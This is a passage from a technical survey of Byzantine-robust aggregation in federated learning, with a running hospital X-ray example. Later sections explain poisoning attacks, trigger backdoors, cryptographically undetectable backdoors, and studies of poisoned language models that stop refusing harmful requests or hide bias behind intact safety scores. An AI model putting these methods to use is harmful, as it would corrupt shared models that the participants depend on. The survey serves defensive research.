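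Momentum does not remove lasting differences between participants. The children's hospital's updates differ from the others in much the same way every round, so averaging over time preserves that difference. Ruan and colleagues proved for robust training in general that momentum removes the lasting error due to random noise, but not the error due to differences in data.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

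Mixing makes honest updates more alike before the robust rule combines them. Bucketing, the older method, puts participants into random groups, averages each group's updates and applies the robust rule to the averages. However, one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average. If ten hospitals are grouped in pairs, three attackers in different pairs corrupt three of the five averages, a majority. Pairing therefore lowers the tolerable share of attackers from just under a half to just under a quarter.

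Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

Here $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $x_i$. In the five-value example, each of the four honest values becomes 1.0, while the malicious 100 becomes about 25.8 because its nearest neighbours are honest. This makes aggregation by the main rule much easier. The computation grows with $dn^2$, about the same as for Krum.

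Allouah and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model with 17 participants, four of them malicious, and gave the honest ones very different data. Without attackers, the model reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each rule's lowest average accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
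| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Random guessing would give about 10%, so Krum alone was useless against the worst attack. Bucketing made the geometric median worse. In theory, nearest-neighbour mixing brings any of the standard rules to the best possible order of error. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) still relies on that result.

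Mixing stops working when honest participants differ too much, because the updates nearest to an honest participant's may then include malicious ones. Wang and colleagues tested mixing with six attackers among 20 participants, and sorted part of the training data by label so that participants saw different digits. Mixing helped the older rules when up to 60% of the data was sorted, but they failed even with mixing when more than 80% was sorted.

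The hospitals could also share less of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) has each participant keep its own final layer and robustly aggregates only the layers before it. Under the paper's assumptions, those shared layers can fit everyone's data, so the lasting differences between honest updates disappear. The hospitals would learn common features of X-rays together, and each would decide separately how to turn them into a diagnosis.

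### Which rules lead in recent comparisons

Wang and colleagues' truncated-quadratic rule did best in their own tests of digit recognition. With six attackers among 20 participants and half the data sorted by label, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 93.4%, compared with 86.8% for the coordinate-wise median, 75.4% for the trimmed mean and 50.3% for Krum. The geometric median and a rule equivalent to centred clipping both fell below 10%.

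Malkani, who did not propose a new rule, viewed centred clipping more favourably. The study used real data on heart disease, breast cancer and skin lesions from four or six hospitals or regions, and included more than 54,000 training runs. Centred clipping had the best overall balance. Without an attack, it scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and 2.5 points higher on the heart data. When the attacker was one of the two largest hospitals in the heart data, or the largest centre in the skin data, the attack itself lowered centred clipping's score by at most 2.9 points. It did less well on the breast cancer data, where an attack by the largest region lowered its score by 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the median.

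Differences in the attacks tested probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues included very large malicious updates from up to 45% of participants, which expose the bias in clipping. Against subtler attacks in the same tests, clipping slightly outperformed the truncated-quadratic rule, perhaps because a rule that ignores distant updates also discards some honest ones. Malkani mostly tested one or two attackers, with simpler models and updates closer to the normal size.

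Studies also disagree about Krum. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) excluded it as too unstable, since selecting one wrong update can ruin the model. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) made it the default because models trained with it learned quickly and remained stable with 40% of participants malicious. Momentum may explain the difference, since it makes the honest updates more similar before Krum selects one.

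A robust rule can do worse than the plain average. In the 2026 study that excluded Krum, 40% of participants poisoned a digit-recognition model. Accuracy was about 88% with the geometric median and 93% with plain averaging. The attackers were a minority, but a robust rule's error can become large as their share approaches half.

### Why data size should not decide the vote

It can be dangerous to weight updates by data size, as federated averaging does, when using a robust rule. In Malkani's skin dataset, one centre had 53.4% of the training images. A median weighted by data size always returned that centre's update, so the other five had essentially no influence even when no centre was malicious. When the large centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

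Malkani trained the same model without the attacking centre to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of that centre's honest data. With the unweighted median, losing the data reduced performance by 7.5 points, and the attack reduced it by another 3.8. With the weighted median, the attack reduced it by 25.1 points. Malkani recommends ignoring data size when filtering the updates and using it only to average those that remain.

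Malkani also assumes that participants report their data sizes truthfully. In the earlier example, a hospital that reported 50,000 images instead of 5,000 would completely control a weighted median.

Unweighted rules are also unfair to some honest hospitals. On the heart data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. Robust rules gave it about half to two-thirds of an equal share of influence. On the other two datasets, the unusual updates tended to come from larger institutions, so the rules reduced those institutions' influence instead.

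### Aggregation without a central server

If the hospitals do not want to depend on the institute, they could send updates or whole models directly to one another, and each could combine what it receives with its own. This would also let a malicious hospital send different values to different neighbours.

Suppose all five hospitals in the first example exchange values and use the trimmed mean. The attacker sends 100 to one honest hospital, which gets 1.03, and −100 to another, which gets 0.97. The honest hospitals are still closer together than before, but they no longer have the same model, so their next updates will differ more, and the attacker can do this again every round.

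The network's layout also matters, because an honest majority overall doesn't guarantee one in every neighbourhood. If two of ten hospitals are malicious and both are connected to an honest hospital with only three neighbours, that hospital has two honest updates, including its own, and two malicious ones. Honest groups can also stop receiving each other's influence. If a single link joins two groups of five hospitals, the hospital at each end of the link receives only one update from the other group. A robust rule may discard that update as an outlier, and relaxing the rule to let it through gives a malicious neighbour the same influence.

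Participants do have one advantage over a server: each has an update that it can trust, namely its own. Allouah and colleagues describe earlier peer-to-peer work that used this update as the reference point for finding nearest neighbours. Centred clipping adapts in the same way. Hospital $i$ starts from its own model and limits how far each neighbour can pull it:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_j - x_i\|}\right)$$

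Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that hospital $i$ gives to neighbour $j$. No neighbour can move the model by more than $a_{ij}\tau$ in one step, whatever it sends. The children's hospital benefits less, because its own model is an unusual starting point and a small radius $\tau$ would keep the result close to it.

The hospitals can instead use a broadcast protocol to make sure everyone receives the same updates. They each apply the same robust rule and get the same result, as if they had a server. Without digital signatures, such protocols require more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest, so ten hospitals could tolerate three attackers. With signatures, two hospitals can compare messages and prove that a third signed different updates for the same round. Even without these checks, ten hospitals need 90 transfers per round to send every update to all the others, compared with 20 when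 a server collects the updates and returns the result.

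## How much error robust aggregation must leave

No aggregation rule can always recover the exact average of the honest hospitals' updates, because those updates differ and there is no certain way to identify the honest hospitals. Researchers have worked out how large the remaining error must be, and training for longer does not remove it.

The calculation needs a measure of a rule's accuracy, and Allouah and colleagues introduced the current standard one when they proposed nearest-neighbour mixing. Suppose a rule $F$ combines $n$ updates, of which $f$ are malicious. Any group $S$ of $n-f$ participants could be the honest one. The rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, whatever the updates are, every such group satisfies

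$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - m_S\|^2 \le \kappa\, V_S$$

Here $m_S$ is the group's average, and $V_S$ is its variance, the average squared distance of its members from $m_S$. The left side is the squared distance between $m_S$ and the rule's output. A smaller $\kappa$ means a more accurate rule.

### An honest outlier looks like an attacker

Suppose four hospitals send the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 for one of the model's weights, and one hospital may be malicious. If the three hospitals that sent 0 are the honest ones, their values have zero variance, so the rule must output exactly 0.

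But the honest group could also be two of the zeros and the 4. Its average is $4/3$ and its variance is $32/9$. The rule receives the same four numbers, so it still outputs 0, and the squared error is $16/9$. That is half the variance, so $\kappa$ can't be below $1/2$.

With $n-f$ zeros and $f$ ones, the same argument gives a limit for every rule:

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

The limit grows without bound as $f$ approaches half of $n$, and at half no finite $\kappa$ works. If four hospitals send 0, 0, 4 and 4 and two are malicious, the output would have to be both 0 and 4, because either the zeros or the fours could be the honest values.

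The hospital that sent 4 might be an attacker or a children's hospital with unusual patients. A better formula can't distinguish the two cases, because the updates are identical in both. The aggregator would need other information, such as the clean reference data that FLTrust uses.

### How close the known rules come

The table compares the limit for ten hospitals with proven values of $\kappa$. Allouah and colleagues proved the values for the trimmed mean and the two medians, and Bareilles and colleagues proved those for Krum and Multi-Krum.

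| | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 3 malicious | 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 17 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 12 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 7.8 | 10 | 17 |

These values are guaranteed upper bounds, so a rule's true $\kappa$ may be lower. Bareilles and colleagues define the true $\kappa$ as the smallest value that satisfies the inequality for all updates, and point out that some constants researchers had considered tight are not.

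They also found a case that Multi-Krum handles badly. Suppose one hospital sends −1, eight send 0 and one sends 0.99. Multi-Krum drops the −1, because it is slightly farther from the rest, and averages the other nine values to get 0.11. If the hospital that sent 0.99 is the attacker, the rule has discarded an honest update and kept the malicious one. The honest average is −0.11, so the squared error is almost half the honest variance, about four times the limit of $1/8$.

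For the medians and Krum, part of the gap is unavoidable even when attackers are very rare. If 50 honest participants send −1 and 50 send 1, the honest average is 0. A single attacker who also sends 1 creates a majority, so the median and Krum both output 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and outputs about 0.01.

### From one round to a whole training run

A training run repeats the aggregation many times, and one might hope that the errors cancel out. Allouah and colleagues proved a bound for participants that send exact gradients. Let $\bar\ell(w)$ be the average error of a model with weights $w$ on the honest participants' data, and suppose the variance of their gradients is never more than $G^2$. After $T$ rounds, robust training finds weights for which

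$$\|\nabla\bar\ell(w)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\bar\ell(w_0)-\bar\ell^*)}{T}$$

$L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $w_0$ denotes the starting weights and $\bar\ell^*$ is the lowest possible error. When the gradient is zero, small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error. The last term shrinks as training continues, but the error floor, $4\kappa G^2$, does not. The floor is proportional to the heterogeneity $G^2$, which measures how much honest participants differ.

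The four hospitals show why extra rounds don't help. Suppose each hospital's error is $(w-a_i)^2/2$, where the best weight $a_i$ is 0 for three hospitals and 4 for the fourth. Each gradient is $w-a_i$, so in every round three hospitals send the same value and the fourth sends a value 4 lower. The rule has to output the value the three agree on, so training settles at $w=0$. If the fourth hospital is honest and one of the others is malicious, the best weight for the honest hospitals is $4/3$. At $w=0$, the square of their average gradient is $16/9$, which equals $\kappa G^2$ for $\kappa=1/2$ and $G^2=32/9$.

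Random noise in the gradients also raises the minimum error, unless participants use momentum. Ruan and colleagues tested noise and data heterogeneity separately by training a digit-recognition model with 17 honest participants. When the participants had similar data and used batches of one image, robust training did much worse than plain averaging without momentum, but about as well with it. When they had very different data and used batches of 64, robust training did worse with or without momentum.

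### Why the breaking point can be well below half

The bound assumes that one value of $G$ works for all possible weights. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this fails even in simple regression. In their example, one participant's gradient is $w$ and the other's is always 0, so the variance is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore allow the variance to grow with the average gradient. With $H$ as the set of honest participants, the assumption is

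$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla\ell_i(w)-\nabla\bar\ell(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla\bar\ell(w)\|^2$$

In the example, $G=0$ and $B^2=1$ are enough. Under this assumption, they proved that no training method can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The breaking point is a half if $B=0$, a third if $B^2=1$ and a quarter if $B^2=2$. Below it, the unavoidable error is proportional to $G^2 f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. For ten hospitals with two attackers, the factor multiplying $G^2$ rises from $1/3$ at $B=0$ to 1 at $B^2=2$, and at $B^2=3$ the error is unbounded.

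The proof compares two situations that the aggregator can't tell apart because the hospitals send the same updates in both. Suppose two hospitals pull a weight strongly towards a value $z$, two pull it strongly towards 0, and the other six pull it very weakly towards 0. The best weight for the honest hospitals is close to $z$ if the pair pulling strongly towards 0 is malicious, but 0 if the pair pulling towards $z$ is malicious. The value $z$ can be arbitrarily far from 0 once $B^2$ reaches 3.

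A rare disease could produce this pattern. If six of the ten hospitals never see the disease, they provide almost no information about the weights used to recognise it. The other four determine those weights, and if two of them are malicious, they make up half of that group but only a fifth of all the hospitals.

Allouah and colleagues also tested this with ten honest participants, each with images of only one digit. They added one to nine attackers that sent reversed gradients. The trimmed mean, both medians and Krum failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the total, even with nearest-neighbour mixing. This agrees with a breaking point below half, but the rules' inaccuracy may also have contributed to the failures.

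That inaccuracy matters because the known guarantees require roughly $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With one attacker among ten hospitals, a perfect rule could handle any $B^2$ below 8, but the guarantee for the trimmed mean covers only values up to about 1.2. Training also slows as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1.

Ruan and colleagues proved in 2026 that, with momentum, the floor is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

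They also proved that $\kappa$ alone cannot guarantee a better order than this. Their proof constructs a rule that makes the largest error its $\kappa$ allows, in a consistent direction, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. A particular rule may still do better on particular data.

Toso and colleagues calculated what determines $G$ and $B$ in regression. In linear regression, $B^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of new examples each participant uses per round, so large enough batches satisfy the condition for any fixed $\kappa$. Real differences between the participants' best models remain in $G$ and still cause an error floor.

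This is consistent with the lower breaking point, because Toso et al. assume that every participant's inputs have the same standardised spread. That assumption rules out the case in which six hospitals have almost no information about a weight. For the result to apply, the hospitals would also need new X-rays every round, but each has only 5,000 and has to reuse them.

### Guessing the number of attackers

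Krum and the trimmed mean need a value for $f$, but the hospitals don't know how many of them are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the rule uses a guess $\hat f$ instead.

If the guess is too low, the error can be unlimited. A trimmed mean set for three attackers removes the three highest values, so if four attackers send huge numbers, one of those numbers stays in the average. If the guess is high enough, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is

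$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

This value grows with $\hat f$, so excessive caution adds error even when everyone is honest. If all four hospitals in the earlier example are honest, their average is 1, but a rule that guards against one attacker still has to output 0. Its squared error is 1 and the variance is 3, so the ratio is $1/3$, as the formula predicts.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 16 participants on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives the model's accuracy when the participants had very different data and when they had similar data.

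| Guess $\hat f$ | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers and very different data, underestimating the number of attackers by one reduced accuracy by 43 percentage points, while overestimating it by three reduced accuracy by 11. Guessing high is therefore safer, and with similar data it loses very little accuracy. But the hospitals have different patients, so a guess of seven could lose them a third of the accuracy they would have had without any defence.

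The median doesn't require a guess $\hat f$, but it still leaves the error that comes with a high one. For each weight, it equals a trimmed mean with the highest possible $\hat f$, so it always guards against nearly half the participants.

### Adding differential privacy

A model can reveal information about its training data even if the updates stay secret. Differential privacy limits this by making the output almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's or institution's data changes. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $Q$ of possible outputs,

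$$P[A(D)\in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in Q] + \delta$$

Neighbouring datasets usually differ in one record. In the stricter user-level version, they differ in all of one participant's data. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, replacing all of one hospital's X-rays makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

Training procedures achieve this by adding random noise, which makes robustness harder. The noise has to hide each hospital's contribution, while the aggregation rule relies on the differences between contributions to limit attackers. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved that the squared gradient of the honest average error must in the worst case be at least of the order of

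$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \Big(1+\frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

The first term is the familiar error from robustness, and the second is the error that privacy adds for a model with $d$ weights. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the second term. If 250 of 1,000 participants are malicious, that term is about 2.2 times as large as if all 1,000 were honest, mainly because the error from hiding each participant is spread over fewer honest ones.

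The error added by user-level privacy falls with the square of the number of honest participants, so this kind of privacy suits thousands of phones much better than ten hospitals. Collecting more X-rays per hospital doesn't reduce this error in the worst case, where all of a hospital's records are identical.

Xiang and colleagues also designed a method that comes close to this limit. The server mixes each submission with the previous round's noisy result, which shrinks the differences between submissions. It then takes a trimmed mean and adds noise. Without the mixing, the error from the noise could grow with the number of rounds.

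The trimmed mean works well here because one participant can change it only slightly. In the earlier example with values of −1 and 1, changing a single 1 to −1 moves the trimmed mean by only about 0.02 but moves the median from 1 to −1, so the median needs much more noise to hide one participant. In tests on images of digits and clothing with 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave useful accuracy within this design once the researchers required privacy.

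The method matches the lower bound only for strongly convex problems, whose error function has a single bowl-shaped minimum, and even then only up to constants and a factor that depends on the function's shape. A gap remains for neural networks, which aren't strongly convex. The design also assumes a trusted server. The noise protects a hospital from other participants and from people who study the published model, but the research institute would still see the hospital's individual updates.

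### Where practice departs from the assumptions

Most of these theorems assume that every participant sends one gradient per round and that the same participants are malicious throughout. In ordinary federated averaging, participants take many local steps per round. Chen's theorems cover several local steps, provided that each step uses all of a participant's data. Federated averaging on phones also uses a random sample of participants in each round. If the same ten hospitals take part in every round and most are honest, the honest majority is guaranteed each time, but a random sample of phones may contain mostly attackers even if most phones are honest.

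The assumptions can also be too pessimistic. If a large model can fit every honest hospital's data at once, the same weights may minimise every hospital's error. $G$ can then be zero, and the error floor disappears as long as $\kappa B^2$ is small enough. This applies only to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee correct answers for new patients.

The constants in the proofs are also a poor guide to choosing a rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing nearly tripled the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy in the digit-recognition test with four attackers among 17 participants. Yet mixing worsens the $\kappa$ that Allouah and colleagues can prove for that setting, raising it from 3.9 to 11.9. They suggest that analysing the average case rather than the worst case might explain the improvement.

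## Poisoning, backdoors and fake identities under robust aggregation

Robust aggregation cannot remove all error, and attackers can exploit what remains. An update of 100 among values close to 1 is easy to filter out, so capable attackers send updates that resemble honest ones but still harm the model. Some want to make the model useless, while others want to plant a backdoor. Both attacks are easier if one attacker can register under many identities.

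### Staying inside the spread of honest updates

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, hid malicious updates in the natural variation between honest ones. For each model weight, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, using only the data on machines they control. They then all send

$$\mu + z\sigma$$

with $z$ as large as they can make it while still controlling the median. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest values that lie even further out than their own. Their shared value is then the median. Baruch and colleagues calculate $z = 1.75$ for this case, but they apply the normal distribution to all 50 participants. A later version of the formula, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), counts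 only the 26 honest ones and gives about 1.43.

Krum is even more vulnerable. If honest values vary independently by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights, two honest updates are typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The malicious update is only $\sigma\sqrt{(1+z^2)d}$ from a typical honest one, which is closer whenever $z$ is below 1. The attackers' copies are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum selects the update whose nearest neighbours are closest, so it tends to select a malicious one.

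*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack on the direction of the aggregate. A training step reduces the honest participants' error only if the aggregate points broadly the same way as their average gradient, meaning that the inner product of the two is positive. Robustness guarantees limit only the distance between them. Late in training, the honest average is close to zero, so even a small deviation from it can reverse the aggregate's direction.

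In one example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average. The median's squared error, measured from that average, is 1.5 times the variance of the honest values. With two attackers among five participants, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, so even a rule with the best possible guarantee could return this result.

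Xie and colleagues tested the attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 25 participants. The median failed when 12 of them (48%) sent a reversed gradient, and it made no progress even when they sent zeros. Krum failed against 11 attackers (44%) whose reversed gradient was at most as long as the honest average, but it resisted a reversed gradient ten times as long. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both attacks as $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $\bar g$ is the estimated honest gradient. The first attack takes $a$ from the standard deviations, and the second uses $a = -\bar g$, so with $\zeta = 1.1$ it sends $-0.1\,\bar g$, a small step backwards.

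In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In every round, the attackers look for the updates that push the aggregate furthest against the direction it would otherwise take. Against the trimmed mean, they only need to send values just outside the honest range. If four honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, a fifth that sends 1.2 moves the trimmed mean to 1.03, the same result as sending 100. Against Krum, the attackers prepare nearly identical copies of a model shifted against the expected direction, and halve the shift until Krum would select one of them.

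The table shows accuracy before and after the Baruch and Fang attacks, when 20% of participants are malicious and the attackers see only the data on their own machines. The tissue images come from patients with colorectal cancer. Baruch and colleagues report relative losses, which are converted to accuracies here using their 59.6% accuracy without an attack or a defence.

| Rule | Photographs (Baruch and colleagues) | Digits (Fang and colleagues) | Tissue images (Fang and colleagues) |
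|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60% → 43% | – | – |
| Krum | 60% → 20% | 89% → 25% | 71% → 27% |
| Bulyan | 60% → 29% | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 60% → 33% | 94% → 86% | 83% → 31% |
| Median | – | 94% → 72% | 83% → 43% |

Plain averaging did best against Baruch's attack because the honest 80% diluted the small shifts, though a single cruder attacker would ruin the average. Fang and colleagues also gave the aggregator the exact number of attackers, which is an unrealistic advantage. Their results don't contradict the proofs for the trimmed mean and the median, because those proofs describe how the error shrinks as the data grow and ignore constant factors. In practice, a constant factor of 100 in the error can ruin a model.

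### How current defences fare

A defence that stops these attacks may still fail against an attack designed to evade it. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports that rules with the strongest guarantees stop many attacks that don't adapt to the defence. But DnC, which looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most, fails against attackers who spread their changes over other directions.

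No single attack is the most damaging in every setting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings. On images of digits, the most damaging attacks included the two subtle ones from Baruch and Xie. On photographs, they included two simple ones, random noise and sign reversal, which researchers often treat as solved.

The benchmark's Mimic attack is especially hard to filter out because the attackers copy an honest participant's update. If three of ten hospitals are malicious and copy the children's hospital, four of the ten updates reflect its patients, and every update the aggregator receives is one that an honest hospital could have sent.

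Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, showed that attackers don't need to communicate. Their scenario is malware that infects many phones. Each phone calculates its honest update $u$ and sends

$$u - \mu\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is a distance rather than a mean, and the phone estimates it from how much the shared model has changed between past rounds. Every phone runs the same code, so they all push backwards without exchanging messages. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of participants are malicious. SignGuard groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative entries and keeps the largest group. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise.

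| Defence | XFED, digits | XFED, photographs | A Little Is Enough, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 76.5 | 38.9 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 18.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 38.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 28.4 | 4.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

On digits, the older statistical rules did far better than SignGuard and FLAME, which fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Mouri and colleagues call the 2019 attack ineffective in most cases, but it still lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 39 points on photographs. Only FLTrust stayed accurate throughout. Mouri and colleagues object that its use of clean reference data violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. That objection doesn't apply if the research institute can collect suitable X-rays of its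 own.

All these tests used fairly small classifiers. With language models, the harm may not show up as lower accuracy, and there may be no attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) considers participants who don't know that their chat logs or web text contain hate speech or dangerous instructions. Training on this material makes the shared model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If most participants have some of it, their updates are similar, so a robust rule has no outliers to remove.

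A deliberate attack can also leave a model's safety score intact. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each participant trained a language model on 500 examples of following instructions, 3% of them about safety. The shared model scored 95 for safety, compared with 38.5 without the safety examples. It kept a high score after an attack that used safety training to inject bias, so someone who checked only that score would have missed the attack. The experiment used plain averaging, so it doesn't show whether a robust rule would have helped.

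### Why backdoors pass the usual checks

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs with a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a hospital could train the shared model to answer "healthy" whenever an X-ray has a small bright square in one corner. Testing the model on ordinary X-rays would not reveal the backdoor.

Baruch and colleagues planted such a backdoor with 12 malicious participants out of 51. Their trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square, and they kept every weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. On images of digits, the model gave the attackers' label to at least 99.9% of images with the trigger under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than one point. On photographs, the backdoor worked on 81% of images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, and accuracy on normal images fell by 4 and 7 points respectively.

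These updates are well within the error that the robustness theorems allow. If every weight shifts by at most 0.2 standard deviations, the update's squared distance from the honest mean is at most about 4% of the honest variance. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below 44% of that variance. Krum could therefore select the backdoored update itself, and its squared error would still be only about a tenth of the best possible guarantee.

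The convergence theorems leave a separate gap because they concern the average error on honest participants' data. If none of the hospitals' 50,000 X-rays has a bright square in the corner, the model's answer to such an image doesn't affect that average. Many sets of weights can have the same low error and differ only in their answers to images that nobody has. The theorems guarantee that training approaches one of these sets, up to the error floor, but they don't determine which one.

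Attackers have several ways to make a backdoor stronger or harder to remove, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe:

- In model replacement, the attacker multiplies its change to cancel the averaging. With ten equally weighted hospitals, it multiplies by ten, and the average becomes roughly the attacker's own model. A limit on the size of updates prevents this.
- A distributed backdoor divides the trigger among several attackers. Each trains on one piece, and the complete pattern activates the backdoor later.
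- Neurotoxin changes mainly the weights that honest participants rarely update, so later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.
- An edge-case backdoor uses unusual but natural inputs, such as digits in old handwriting, instead of an artificial pattern.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a finished model can't, in general, reveal whether it has a backdoor, provided standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

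Their first construction adds a digital signature check to any finished classifier $h$. The model reads part of the input, such as the least significant digits of the pixel values, as a message $m$ and a signature $s$. If 1 means pneumonia and −1 means healthy, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

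Whoever has the secret key can reverse any diagnosis with a change too faint to see. Nobody else can feasibly find even one X-ray on which the two models disagree. Seeing doctored images doesn't help anyone produce new ones. This guarantee applies to people who can only send the model inputs. Someone who examines its weights might find the signature check.

The second construction also withstands that inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even given the weights and all the training data.

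A proof of correct training is therefore not enough if the trainer chose the random numbers. The verifier would have to supply them, or several parties would have to generate them with a joint coin toss. In federated learning, the institute sends out the starting weights, so the hospitals would be wise to generate them jointly.

Extra training doesn't reliably remove these backdoors, and the signature-based kind can be built to survive it. Another defence is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's hidden changes, but an attacker who knows about the noise in advance can plan for it.

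The proof assumes that the attacker trains the whole model, so it applies more directly to a company that trains a model for someone else than to the ten hospitals. A malicious hospital would send only one of ten updates, and the proof does not show that a single participant could plant an undetectable backdoor through a robust aggregation rule.

### The dispute over realistic numbers of attackers

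Most of these experiments assume that at least a fifth of participants are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for deployed systems. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At their estimate of $25 per device, the phones alone would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to get past the phones' security and keep the malicious code up to date. Anyone with such access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

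"Back to the Drawing Board" (2022) puts the realistic share of malicious phones at no more than 0.01% when attackers write their own updates, and 0.1% when they can only alter the training data. Random selection then protects the model. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

With plain averaging, malicious updates from just 0.01% of participants still reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. A simple limit on the length of each update kept the loss below one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. The limit also takes much less computation than Krum or the trimmed mean. When the strongest attack continued for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points with the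 limit alone and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

This argument is convincing for large phone networks whose operator checks that the devices and the app are genuine. But it covers only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so it offers little reassurance about backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already prevents mass registration of fake accounts.

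Mouri and colleagues reply that malware could infect a large share of phones without central coordination. Their attack does avoid the need to coordinate the phones, but the attacker must still infect them, and their main results assume that 20% are infected.

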